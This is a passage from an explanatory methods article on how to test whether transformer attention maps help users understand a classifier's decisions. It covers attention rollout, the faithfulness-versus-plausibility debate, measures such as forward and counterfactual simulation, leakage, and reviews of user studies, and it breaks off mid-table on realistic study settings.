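# Testing whether attention maps help users understand a model's decisions, in controlled and realistic settings

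## What an attention map shows and what it leaves out

An attention map displays the weights that a neural network gave to the parts of its input. It is usually a heatmap laid over the words of a text or the regions of an image, with darker colour where the weight is larger. Developers often offer these maps to users as explanations of a model's decisions. Whether a map explains a decision to the person reading it has to be tested, and the test needs some care because people can interpret the same map in quite different ways.

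Researchers have tried attention maps with users on tasks that include medical document classification. Suppose a classifier that sorts medical abstracts by type of study labels one "randomised trial", and the screen shades "placebo" dark blue, "patients" a lighter blue and "weeks" hardly at all. A reader may conclude that the classifier chose the label because of "placebo", and expect the label to change if the word is deleted. Or she may only notice that "placebo" is the word she would have looked for herself, and feel reassured. She needs to know where the numbers behind the shading come from to judge which of these conclusions it supports.

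### From scores to weights

Most current classifiers of this kind are transformers, networks that consist largely of stacked attention layers. The model splits the abstract into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Image models do the same with small square patches. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) gives the equations, which are the same for text and images. In each layer, the model computes three more vectors from each token, called the query, key and value. To update a token, the model scores every token in the text by taking the dot product of the first token's query with the other's key and scaling the result. The softmax function turns these scores into weights between 0 and 1. The model then multiplies each value vector by its weight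 and adds the sum of the results to the token's own vector.

Classifiers such as BERT, an early transformer for text, add a classification token that doesn't stand for any word. The label depends on this token's final vector, so a map of a classification decision usually shows the weights used to combine information from the words into this token.

Suppose a model's attention scores for "placebo", "patients" and "weeks" are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total of 11.11. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

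This arithmetic alone limits what the map can show. The weights always sum to 1, so even an abstract with no relevant words has a full unit of weight spread across its words. The weights are also never negative, so a word that pushed the model away from its label can be as dark as one that pushed towards it.

The sum also depends on the value vectors, which are multiplied by the weights and differ in length. Suppose the value vector of "placebo" has length 0.1 and that of "weeks" has length 4. The contribution of "placebo" then has length 0.67 × 0.1, or 0.067, and that of "weeks" has length 0.09 × 4, or 0.36. So "weeks", the palest word on the screen, contributes more than five times as much as "placebo", the darkest.

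*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the length of the vectors being weighted matters in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT puts very large weights on punctuation and on the token that separates two passages. The vectors for these tokens turned out to be short, so their contributions were small. For the separator token, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. This fits an older guess that a head's weight goes to the separator when there is nothing to collect from other tokens, because the weight has to go somewhere. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so a display that leaves out special tokens and punctuation avoids the worst of the problem, but not all of it, because vector lengths in a typical head still varied by about a fifth around their average.

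### From weights to a picture

The explanation so far has used one set of weights, but a transformer layer contains several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The common base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables of weights for a single abstract. Reducing them to one picture requires choices that affect what the map shows.

The simplest way to combine heads is to average them. Averaging the head with weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 with a second head that has the reverse, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, gives about 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38. The map then shows "placebo" and "weeks" as equally important and "patients" as a little less so. Neither head produced that pattern, and nobody could tell from the map that the heads disagree. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, make the same complaint about vision transformers,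 where heads with flat weights dilute the strong signals of the others. Their method keeps the heads separate until the end and discards values close to each head's mean.

Averaging attention weights over heads is common. In *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) averaged the classification token's attention weights over all heads in the last layer of a small BERT variant, then coloured the words of film texts in shades of blue according to those averages. They compared these attention maps with saliency maps based on LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction. Both methods give positive and negative scores, but the researchers set the negative ones to zero to make the displays comparable. As a result, the saliency maps no longer showed which words counted against the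 prediction, information that attention maps also lack.

A last-layer map has a further weakness. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "placebo" is no longer the vector of that word alone, since every earlier layer has mixed in material from other words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Transformers carry a copy of each token's vector past the attention step and add it back in afterwards (a residual connection). Rollout stands in for this copy with the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With W the head-averaged weight matrix of a layer, the calculation is:

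A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I, for each layer

Rollout = A(last layer) × … × A(layer 2) × A(layer 1)

Two layers and two words are enough to see the effect. In layer 2 the classification token gives "placebo" a weight of 0.8 and "weeks" 0.2, and a last-layer map would stop there. But suppose that in layer 1 the position of "placebo" took all its attention input from "weeks", while the other two positions took theirs from themselves. After the halving, the layer-2 row of the classification token reads 0.5 for itself, 0.4 for "placebo" and 0.1 for "weeks". Half of that 0.4 traces back to "weeks". The rollout value is therefore 0.2 for "placebo" and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 for "weeks", and the order of the two words has flipped. (Some later papers, among them *GMAR* (2025), which presents a variant that weights heads by their gradients, write A as W + I without the halving. That multiplies the whole map by a constant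 and leaves the ranking alone.)

Abnar and Zuidema checked rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn, measured how much the predicted probability changed, and correlated these changes with the raw attention weights and with rollout's scores. In the last layer, the mean rank correlation was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. The choice of layer mattered about as much as the choice of method, since the raw weights reached 0.69 in the first layer and fell to −0.11 in the third. Rollout barely helped on a sentiment classifier, where the last-layer correlation with gradient-based importance was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout, both close to zero. These were small models from 2020, and all were encoders, in which each token can draw on the whole text. In decoders, the type behind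 most chat models, a token can draw only on what precedes it. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour the opening words in such models unless corrected.

Rollout also leaves out the model's output. It estimates what reached the classification token, regardless of which class scored highest (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026). A reader who asks why an abstract was labelled "randomised trial" rather than "review" would see the same rollout map for both labels. In *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, Jo, Jang and Park (2026) compared each method's map for the predicted class with its map for the runner-up. Rollout's class sensitivity was 0.000 after rounding in all four sizes of vision transformer. Rollout also doesn't track how the vectors themselves change. *Interior interpretability with attention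 rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for the propagation encoded in the rollout matrix, not for how the model's internal states actually evolve. The "attention map" that participants see in a study therefore depends on choices made beforehand, and the study's report should give the layer, the treatment of heads and any rollout formula.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

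Researchers were arguing over whether attention weights explain anything before most of them had turned to transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if the weights correctly indicate why a model made its prediction, they should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

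Attention weights did not consistently agree with gradient-based measures of importance, and changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. The rank correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance averaged 0.37 on film reviews and was about 0.1 on a task of sorting newsgroup posts. When the researchers replaced the recurrent encoder with a much simpler one that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the correlation was low because the recurrent encoder mixes information between words before attention is applied. The researchers also altered the attention weights of trained models while holding everything else fixed, and often found a very different set that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the altered map highlighted "was",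 but the output was 0.01 in both cases. The researchers acknowledged that gradients are not ground truth either, and that how strong the agreement should be is subjective.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, disconnects them from those parameters and does not show that any real model would produce the new weights. They also rejected the idea that an explanation must be the only one possible, arguing that attention offers an explanation and that the existence of a second does not make it false.

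Their own tests began by checking whether the model needs attention at all, which is still worth doing. The classifier for news articles scored 0.960 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, when all weights were fixed to be equal, and 0.964 with learned weights. A map of the weights can explain little on such a task. Next they used the learned weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the original model's weights, so the original weights carried information about which words matter. Finally they trained whole models to match the original's predictions with weights as different as possible. They succeeded, though the resulting weights were less extreme than the hand-altered ones and mostly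 worked poorly in the simpler network, which scored 0.503 with them on the diabetes task.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that recurrent models can reach nearly the same predictions with clearly different attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that this should give pause to anyone who wants one true account from attention. The dispute was over whether that is the right goal. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned why anyone who wants to rank input words by their responsibility for a prediction would prefer attention to saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. It also observed that the user in this debate is usually an implied model developer, for whom correctness is what matters. A 2023 survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models*, judged the dispute "unlikely to be resolved soon".

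Work on transformers from 2025 and 2026 has changed how attention weights are used more than it has settled whether they explain a model's decisions. Eggen and colleagues state that the weights do not directly determine a model's output but reflect patterns of influence between tokens, and they combine the weights with gradients. Jo and colleagues likewise add gradient information to rollout. This raised the insertion score, which tracks the model's confidence as the highlighted patches are restored to the image, from 0.654 to 0.755 on a mid-sized vision transformer, but lowered it from 0.533 to 0.510 on the smallest model. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* treats plain rollout as a closer readout of how a transformer routes information than gradient-based maps are. Eggen and colleagues, Jo and colleagues and Ayyar and colleagues each introduce a method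 that improves on raw attention, so they had a reason to find fault with it. Still, none of them recommends presenting raw weights as the reason for a decision.

### Correct, plausible, useful

Much of the disagreement came from conflating separate questions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to distinguish two of them. Correctness, which they and most of the literature call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A third question is whether the map helps a user do something.

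If most of the trials in its training data came from one publisher, the classifier of abstracts could wrongly learn to rely on that publisher's name in the copyright line.

- A map that shades the publisher's name is correct. It looks absurd, though, and a reader who takes it for a glitch will go on predicting the classifier's labels from the word "placebo", and will get them wrong.
- A map that shades "placebo" and "randomly" is plausible and incorrect. It does harm as well, since it confirms the reader in a false idea of how the classifier works.
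- A map can help without being either. Suppose it shades random commas when the label is right and random full stops when it is wrong. A reader who has cracked the code will catch more errors, yet the punctuation had nothing to do with the decision and looks like nonsense.

The last case adapts one from Jacovi and Goldberg, in which an imaginary system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with it because the nicer-looking maps accompany the correct outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that improved user performance is no evidence that a map is correct. They also concluded that a test of a map's correctness should not involve human judgement, because a person who could judge whether the map matched the model's reasoning would not need the map.

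Plausibility and correctness can also diverge in real measurements. Ayyar and colleagues scored several kinds of map on photographs of Mexican buildings. They tested correctness by altering the images and plausibility by comparing the maps with where people had looked. Rollout, an attention map, matched human gaze better than AttnLRP, a saliency map that traces relevance backwards through the network (0.702 against 0.615 on one common index). AttnLRP scored slightly better when they removed the highlighted regions (0.315 against 0.345, where lower is better), but rollout scored much better when they added the regions back in (0.848 against 0.552). So two tests of correctness can rank the same pair of maps in opposite orders, and gaze is only a proxy for what people find convincing.

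To test usefulness, Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran human experiments on whether attention-based maps increased people's trust in the model and their reliance on it. They used only tasks on which attention weights agree well with gradient-based importance, which removes the most common objection to correctness. They concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation even on these tasks. However, trust and reliance are not the same as understanding, and the plausible but incorrect map above might well increase both.

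### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the ways of testing an explanation by who takes part and how realistic the task is. Its terms are still in use.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no experiments with people. The researcher computes a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, as in the correlation, deletion and insertion scores above. This is fast and inexpensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter placed their own tests in this category and left human evaluation to future work. Neither they nor Jain and Wallace tested maps with users in their exchange.

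In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Lay participants are often sufficient, which makes large samples affordable. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or say what change to the input would change the output (counterfactual simulation). For the abstract classifier, volunteers could read short extracts with the shading and guess the label. In one such experiment, Bhan and colleagues had staff of a data science consultancy sort the coloured film texts into two classes while a computer recorded their speed and accuracy.

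Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users as they do their actual work, such as medical researchers screening abstracts for a review, and measures how well the work goes. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered success in such a test strong evidence because it directly tests what the system is for. They also accepted a variant in which experts do only part of the task or an easier version of it. They asked that these studies include a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help other people with the same task. One open problem they listed is how to simplify a task without losing what matters in the real one.

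## Choosing a measure of user understanding

Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, so a study of attention maps has to measure it indirectly, through a task or a question. The choice of measure can determine the result, because the same explanation can help people with one task but not another.

The table applies seven common measures to the classifier of medical abstracts. Six of them assess demonstrated understanding, meaning how well users perform on a task with a right answer. The seventh, a self-rating, records perceived understanding.

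| Measure | Question to the participant | Score | Score without any understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | What label will the classifier give this abstract? | Share of guesses that match the classifier's label | 50% with two equally common labels, otherwise the share of the most common label |
| Predicting correctness | Is the classifier's label right? | Share of correct judgements | 50% if half the labels are right, otherwise the share of the larger group |
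| Counterfactual simulation | Will the label change if "placebo" is deleted? | Share of correct predictions | 50% if half the changes alter the label, otherwise the share of the more common outcome |
| Editing | Can you reword this abstract, keeping its meaning, so that the label changes? | Share of labels flipped, or average drop in the classifier's confidence | No fixed level, so a group without maps supplies it |
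| Choosing between models | Which of two classifiers is more likely to be right here? | Share of correct choices | 50% |
| Stating the rule | How does the classifier decide? | Share of descriptions that mention a known feature of its behaviour | No fixed level, so a group without maps supplies it |
| Self-rating | How far do you agree that you understand the classifier, from 1 to 5? | Average rating | None, since no answer is right or wrong |

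### What a high score does not prove

In forward simulation, the correct answer is the classifier's label, even when that label is wrong. If the classifier is accurate, participants can therefore score well by labelling the items themselves. Suppose there are two labels, the classifier gets 90% of abstracts right, and a participant who knows nothing about it gets 95% right. If their mistakes are unrelated, her labels match the classifier's on 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86 of the abstracts, even though she knows nothing about how it behaves. If the researcher picks test items so that the classifier is wrong on half of them, the same strategy scores 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.50, and scoring higher takes some knowledge of the classifier. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) cites two earlier studies that balanced their items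 for this reason. The drawback is that participants see the classifier make mistakes much more often than it really does.

Chance level also rises when some labels are more common than others. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict the output of a model that answers questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. A blind guess would be right 0.1% of the time. Always guessing "no", the model's most common answer overall, would be right 13.4% of the time, and guessing its most common answer to each question would be right 31.43% of the time. People new to the model scored 21.27%, well above blind guessing but below the last strategy, which doesn't require looking at the photographs. A study should report the accuracy of the best such simple strategy as its chance level.

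People who predict whether a classifier is right may do well by recognising abstracts that are hard for anyone. They then know when the classifier fails without knowing why. Overall accuracy also mixes the ability to tell right labels from wrong ones with a general readiness to answer "right". If 80% of the labels are right, someone who always answers "right" scores 80%. Separate accuracies for right and wrong labels, here 100% and 0%, expose the trick. The statistic d′ (d-prime) combines the two:

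d′ = z(share of right labels judged right) − z(share of wrong labels judged right)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0. A d′ of 0 means that the participant cannot tell right labels from wrong ones, however often she answers "right". Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used d′ this way in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* to test whether people could distinguish the vehicles an object detector would find from those it would miss.

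Counterfactual simulation comes closest to testing what the reader of an attention map usually wants to know, such as whether the label depends on the word "placebo". However, most small changes to a text do not alter its label. If 90% of the deletions in a test leave the label unchanged, a participant who always answers "no change" scores 90%. Even a score well above that is evidence only about the kind of change tested. Someone who can predict the effect of deleting a word may be unable to predict the effect of moving a sentence.

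Editing takes more initiative, but a participant who has learned one influential word can flip many labels without knowing how the classifier combines words. Someone who sees the classifier's confidence while typing can also succeed by trial and error. Participants choosing between two models can take a similar shortcut, since they can easily count each model's mistakes. One participant in Im and colleagues' study had saliency maps to learn from but reported relying on a count of correctly classified images.

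Researchers can score written descriptions only if they already know the model's rule, which in practice often means building the rule into the model. A participant may also name the rule without being able to apply it, or know the rule but not think it worth mentioning.

### When the map gives away the answer

If participants can see the map during the test, the map may reveal the answer, a problem known as leakage. Im and colleagues give the extreme example of a bird detector whose map highlights the upper half of the photograph whenever the model detects a bird and the lower half whenever it does not. Anyone who notices the pattern can predict every output without learning anything about what the model responds to.

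Saliency maps that use different colours to mark evidence for different labels are especially prone to leakage. If blue marks words that favour "randomised trial" and orange marks words that favour "review", the dominant colour will often match the label. A single-colour attention map can still leak the label through position. If a classifier puts most of its weight on the title in reviews and on the methods in trials, for example, a reader could guess the label from where the map is darkest.

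Leaked information only helps people who notice it. Im and colleagues deliberately built a leaking map, which they called an oracle, for a task in which participants chose the better of two image classifiers. The difference between the two classifiers' maps always indicated the correct choice. Participants who had these maps during the test chose correctly 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for participants without maps, a difference that was not statistically significant. So information may have leaked even when participants score poorly with the map on screen, and leakage may also be the reason they score well.

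The usual remedy is to show the map during training and withhold it at test. This rules out leakage from the test maps, but it makes the task depend on memory. In an earlier study by Hase and Bansal, participants saw 16 training examples before the test and said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* by giving participants one test item after every two training items. Withholding the map also means that the test measures what people have learned about the classifier in general, so a map that helps only with the case on screen will appear useless.

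The alternative is to keep the map during the test but make its highlights independent of the class, so that they appear in the same places, with the same size and brightness, equally often for each label. Researchers can arrange this when they design artificial test items. With real inputs, they have to select items that happen to balance, because if they moved the highlights, the map would no longer show the model's attention. This method also suits images better than text, because even when the positions are balanced, users can still read the highlighted word, and "placebo" suggests a trial wherever it appears.

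A researcher can check whether the maps leak the model's output by training a simple program to predict that output from the maps alone. In a related comparison, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a small network to predict whether their model would answer correctly. The network was right 65% of the time when it had the question and features of the photograph, and 73.14% when it had the question and a saliency map from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. The saliency maps therefore carried information about the model's success, although people who saw them did no better than people who did not.

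For forward simulation, withholding the map is safer because balancing cannot rule out every way participants might infer the output from it. Showing the map makes more sense when participants judge whether a label is right, because users normally see the two together and the output is already known. In that task, the map may still simply signal that the label is wrong, as highlighted punctuation did in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system.

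### Attention maps in visual question answering

Two studies of visual question answering, the task of answering questions about images, showed people maps made from the models' actual attention weights. Both studies are now dated because their models chose from fixed lists of answers, and the older model often ignored most of the question.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues recruited 280 crowd workers. Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", paired with 100 photographs, the first 50 for training and the rest for testing. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The researchers compared attention maps over the image and the question with Grad-CAM maps and with bars that showed the model's confidence in its top five answers but didn't name them.

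Without feedback, workers scored 62.66% at predicting whether the model would be correct. Workers who learned after each training item what the model had done scored 13.09 percentage points higher. When workers had to predict the model's exact answer, this feedback raised accuracy from 21.27% to 51.11%. None of the three explanations made a statistically significant difference, whether workers saw them throughout, only in training, or only at test without any feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there. The study could still have missed a modest benefit from the explanations, because its 280 workers were divided among many combinations of task, feedback and explanation.

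Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, used a transformer and asked users to predict only whether it would answer correctly. Their attention maps averaged the last layer's weights over all heads and all input tokens. Users were right 57.18% of the time without maps and 56.87% with them. The maps also made little difference when the model's correct and incorrect answers were considered separately. Users scored 64.02% without maps and 63.16% with them on questions the model answered correctly, and 49.31% and 49.56% on questions it got wrong. These figures give a d′ of 0.34 without maps and 0.33 with them.

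Ray and colleagues explained this by measuring each map's relevance, defined as its rank correlation with a record of where people had looked to answer the same question. Users expected a right answer more often when the maps were more relevant. But average relevance was nearly the same for right answers (0.32) and wrong ones (0.31), so it was a poor guide to whether the model was right. A model can attend to the right object and still misidentify it. In one example, the question was what kind of truck a photograph showed, and the model answered "pickup" for a dump truck even though the map highlighted the truck.

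Making maps more plausible did not solve the problem. When the researchers trained a network to produce maps that resembled human attention, relevance rose to 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, a gap too small to help users much in telling them apart. They then added error maps, which are saliency maps for a second network trained to predict when the model would fail. Grad-CAM produced them by highlighting the regions behind each prediction. Two groups saw an error map alongside a new version of the attention map, and scored 60.00% and 60.13%. The paper's abstract reports a 30% improvement, but these scores are only about 3 points above the score without maps. In one of the groups, accuracy rose by 11 points on the model's mistakes but fell by 4.5 on its right answers, so users had partly just become more suspicious, though d′ did rise to about 0.5 in both groups. No group saw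 the new attention maps on their own, so it isn't clear how much the error maps contributed. The second network was about 70% accurate, so users would probably have done better with a plain warning from it than with its map.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. Their classifiers were mostly recurrent networks with an attention layer, and the explanation was a short list of words from the text, for example those with the largest attention weights. A guesser who saw only this list had to recover the classifier's label. In most experiments the guesser was a simple linear program, and in others a person. The score was:

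Communication success rate = texts on which the guesser's label matches the classifier's ÷ all texts

Attention did better overall than word lists based on gradients or on erasing words from the input. According to Arora and colleagues' summary of the human experiments, both attention and erasure helped people predict the output from the explanation alone.

The results differ largely because the studies make different comparisons. In visual question answering, people without a map still had the photograph and the question, so a map could help only by adding something to them. In Treviso and Martins' test, the guesser had only the word list, and any list that pointed to the right label counted as a success. Their score therefore measures what other studies treat as leakage. But when they trained a program to choose the words, they banned very common words and in most cases hid the classifier's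 label from the program, so that it could not simply learn to send one word for "positive" and another for "negative".

The tasks also differ in how much the highlighted content reveals about the model's answer. The words "superb" and "moving" make it easy to guess that a classifier called a film review positive, but a user who sees a highlighted truck still can't tell whether the model will say "pickup" or "dump". On one set of news articles, a linear classifier that ignored word order was right 95.62% of the time, compared with 96.28% for the recurrent network, so individual words carried nearly all the information needed. Treviso and Martins's results are therefore evidence that attention can pick out informative words. To test whether a map improves understanding, a study should show all participants the full input and only some of them the map.

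### When the measures disagree

Arora and colleagues compared forward simulation with editing in the same experiment. Their classifiers, from 2021 or earlier, sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. People are right about 60% of the time on this task, while the study's version of BERT reached 89.8%. Participants therefore had few firm ideas about what makes a review look fake, and could not predict the classifier's labels well just by judging the reviews themselves. If their mistakes were unrelated to BERT's, people with 60% accuracy would match its labels about 58% of the time.

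The 173 participants each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, they first guessed the classifier's label. They then saw its actual label and confidence, and had up to three minutes to try to change the label by editing the review. The confidence updated as they typed. They could reword the review or remove incidental details, but not change the experience of the hotel it described. They made 7.5 edits per review on average. During training, highlights marked the important words and updated with every edit. During the test, participants saw no highlights, but the confidence still updated as they typed.

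None of the highlights came from attention weights. Two groups saw saliency maps made with LIME or with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. Two more groups saw highlights from a student model, a simple linear classifier that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. One of these also saw a list of the 20 words that the student associated most strongly with each label. The results for BERT were:

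| Explanation during training | Forward simulation accuracy | Labels flipped in training | Labels flipped at test | Drop in confidence at test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Student model's highlights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Student model's highlights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

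No explanation clearly improved forward simulation, and the group without one scored about as well as people would by judging the reviews for themselves. The explanations did differ in how much they helped with editing. Integrated gradients helped while the highlights were on screen, but not at test. At test, only the group with the word list did significantly better than the control group, flipping 18.7 percentage points more labels. The student's highlights alone gave a weaker advantage that was not significant at the 5% level. For a second, linear classifier, a 3-point gain in confidence reduction is reported as significant at the 5% level in the paper's text, but only at the 10% level in its table.

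The group with the word list was the best at flipping BERT's labels but the least accurate at predicting them. Knowing some words that push a classifier towards "fake" is enough to change a label, whereas predicting the label takes some idea of how all the words in the review add up. Editing may also be the more sensitive measure, because a drop in the model's confidence can show partial knowledge that a right-or-wrong guess would miss. Arora and colleagues recommend editing for these reasons. Researchers who use it to test attention maps should describe the result as knowledge of what changes the model's output, which is narrower than understanding its decisions.

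The edits also showed whether people used the highlights. Participants clearly paid attention to the LIME maps, as 67.2% of their first substitutions fell on the 20% of words with the strongest highlights, more than with any other method. But the maps helped them little, as those edits reduced BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the student model.

Qi and colleagues used counterfactual simulation to test how well 68 participants understood an object detector for driving scenes. Participants saw a vehicle that the detector had found, then the same image with a block of noise covering about a twentieth of the box around the vehicle, and judged whether the output would change. They did this before and after a training phase in which everyone saw the detector's hits, misses and false alarms. Half the conditions also included saliency maps made with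 FullGrad-CAM++, a gradient-based method. Accuracy improved after training (p = 0.009), but it did not improve significantly more with the maps than without them (p = 0.713). If everyone had seen the maps, the researchers could easily have credited the maps with the improvement.

Training also made participants better at predicting the detector's false alarms, but not at telling its hits from its misses. The maps made no detectable difference to either. This may be because the places where people looked while predicting the detector's behaviour, as recorded by eye tracking, were about as good a guide to what affected its output as the saliency maps. A map cannot teach people much if it highlights what they would have looked at anyway, so the choice of task matters here too. Qi and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies of image classifiers in which saliency maps did help.

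Im and colleagues added written descriptions to two tasks with right answers. They recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and excluded one. In the first task, participants compared a classifier that detected trains and buses with one that had wrongly learned from its training images to detect cars, vans and trucks. In the second, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a classifier's output. The maps came from Grad-CAM, the oracle, or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Some participants saw the maps only during their own training, while others also saw them during the test.

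No type of map significantly improved accuracy on either task. SmoothGrad's results in the comparison of classifiers were the least stable. Participants scored 67.8% with no maps, 80.0% if they saw SmoothGrad maps only in training, and 48.9% if they also had them at test. With about six people in each group, both differences from the no-map score could be due to chance. Participants who had maps at test mostly described reading each map individually, while those who had seen them only in training more often relied on similar examples.

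The paper concludes that explanations helped users describe the models more accurately, but the figures support this only for the oracle maps in the first task. In that task, 5 of 12 participants with oracle maps mentioned that one classifier reacted to cars, compared with 1 of 6 without maps and 3 of 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In the blurring task, participants without maps did better. Five of the six mentioned the key fact that blurring did not change the output when the classifier had detected no train or bus, compared with 4 of 12 with oracle maps and 3 of 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Some participants with Grad-CAM maps wrote instead about viewing angles or streaks of similar colour. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a map can distract people from a simple rule they would otherwise have noticed.

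### What self-ratings leave out

Self-ratings are easy to collect and often more favourable than other measures of understanding. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation graphics for seven models, including one that predicts credit risk and another that detects faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each graphic once on its own and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a large language model, explaining how to read it. Each time, participants rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5.

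The text raised the average rating by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.43). Ratings of trust in the prediction rose by 0.26. Two of the seven graphics were heatmaps, neither made from attention weights. The gain in perceived understanding was 0.19 points for the heatmap over a job applicant's biography and 0.53 for the one over a circuit board. Participants saw the graphic in both conditions, so the experiment measured the effect of the text, not of the heatmaps.

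The texts also contained more than explanations. The circuit board text included the claim that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Reading that could easily make someone more confident without helping them understand why the model had rejected this particular board.

Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their texts may have created an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for future work. Their participants never had to predict an output, say what would change it or spot a mistake. The researchers could have tested whether the higher ratings came with better knowledge of the model by asking one counterfactual question after each graphic, such as whether the board would still fail if the yellow region were covered.

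## Choosing between minimal stimuli and a realistic interface

After choosing a measure, researchers must decide how closely the study should resemble real use. At one extreme are minimal stimuli, which are simplified and often artificial test items that isolate the factor under study. For the classifier of medical abstracts, these could be rows of six made-up words that a small network sorts into two classes by a known rule, with shading to show its attention. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also uses a synthetic task, with time-series data. At the other extreme, medical researchers screen real abstracts in their usual software, where the map is one of many items on the screen. Carvallo et al. (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, came closer to this second extreme by showing a transformer's attention maps in the interface of Epistemonikos, a database of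 medical evidence.

In either setting, if users are randomly assigned to see the map or not, a difference between the groups too large to be chance is an effect of showing it. Minimal stimuli make it easier to tell why the map had that effect. Nobody has prior ideas about made-up words, the researcher decides how often the network is wrong, and everyone has the same layout and time limit, so little besides the information in the shading could help. In the screening software, a map might also help by making readers slow down or by happening to draw their eyes to the title. But only a study in the software can show whether the map still helps when users have deadlines, habits and competing information. A study's ecological validity is the degree to which its task, users and interface match the conditions of actual use.

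### What changes between the two settings

Realism involves at least eight separate choices. The table gives the usual consequences of making each one more realistic.

| Change towards realism | Attributing an effect to the map's content | Variance | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: from predicting labels to deciding which studies to include | Harder, because users can do the task without understanding the classifier | Higher, because users differ in skill | Covers the job itself |
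| Stimuli: from made-up words to real abstracts | Harder, because the highlighted words have meanings of their own | Higher, because abstracts differ in length and difficulty | Covers the kinds of abstract in the sample |
| Users: from volunteers to medical researchers | Harder, because experts may already know the answer | Often higher, because experience differs and few experts are available | Covers the intended users |
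| Model: from a known rule to the deployed classifier | Harder, because nobody knows exactly what drives its labels | Higher, because the map may be correct for some abstracts and not others | Covers that version of the classifier |
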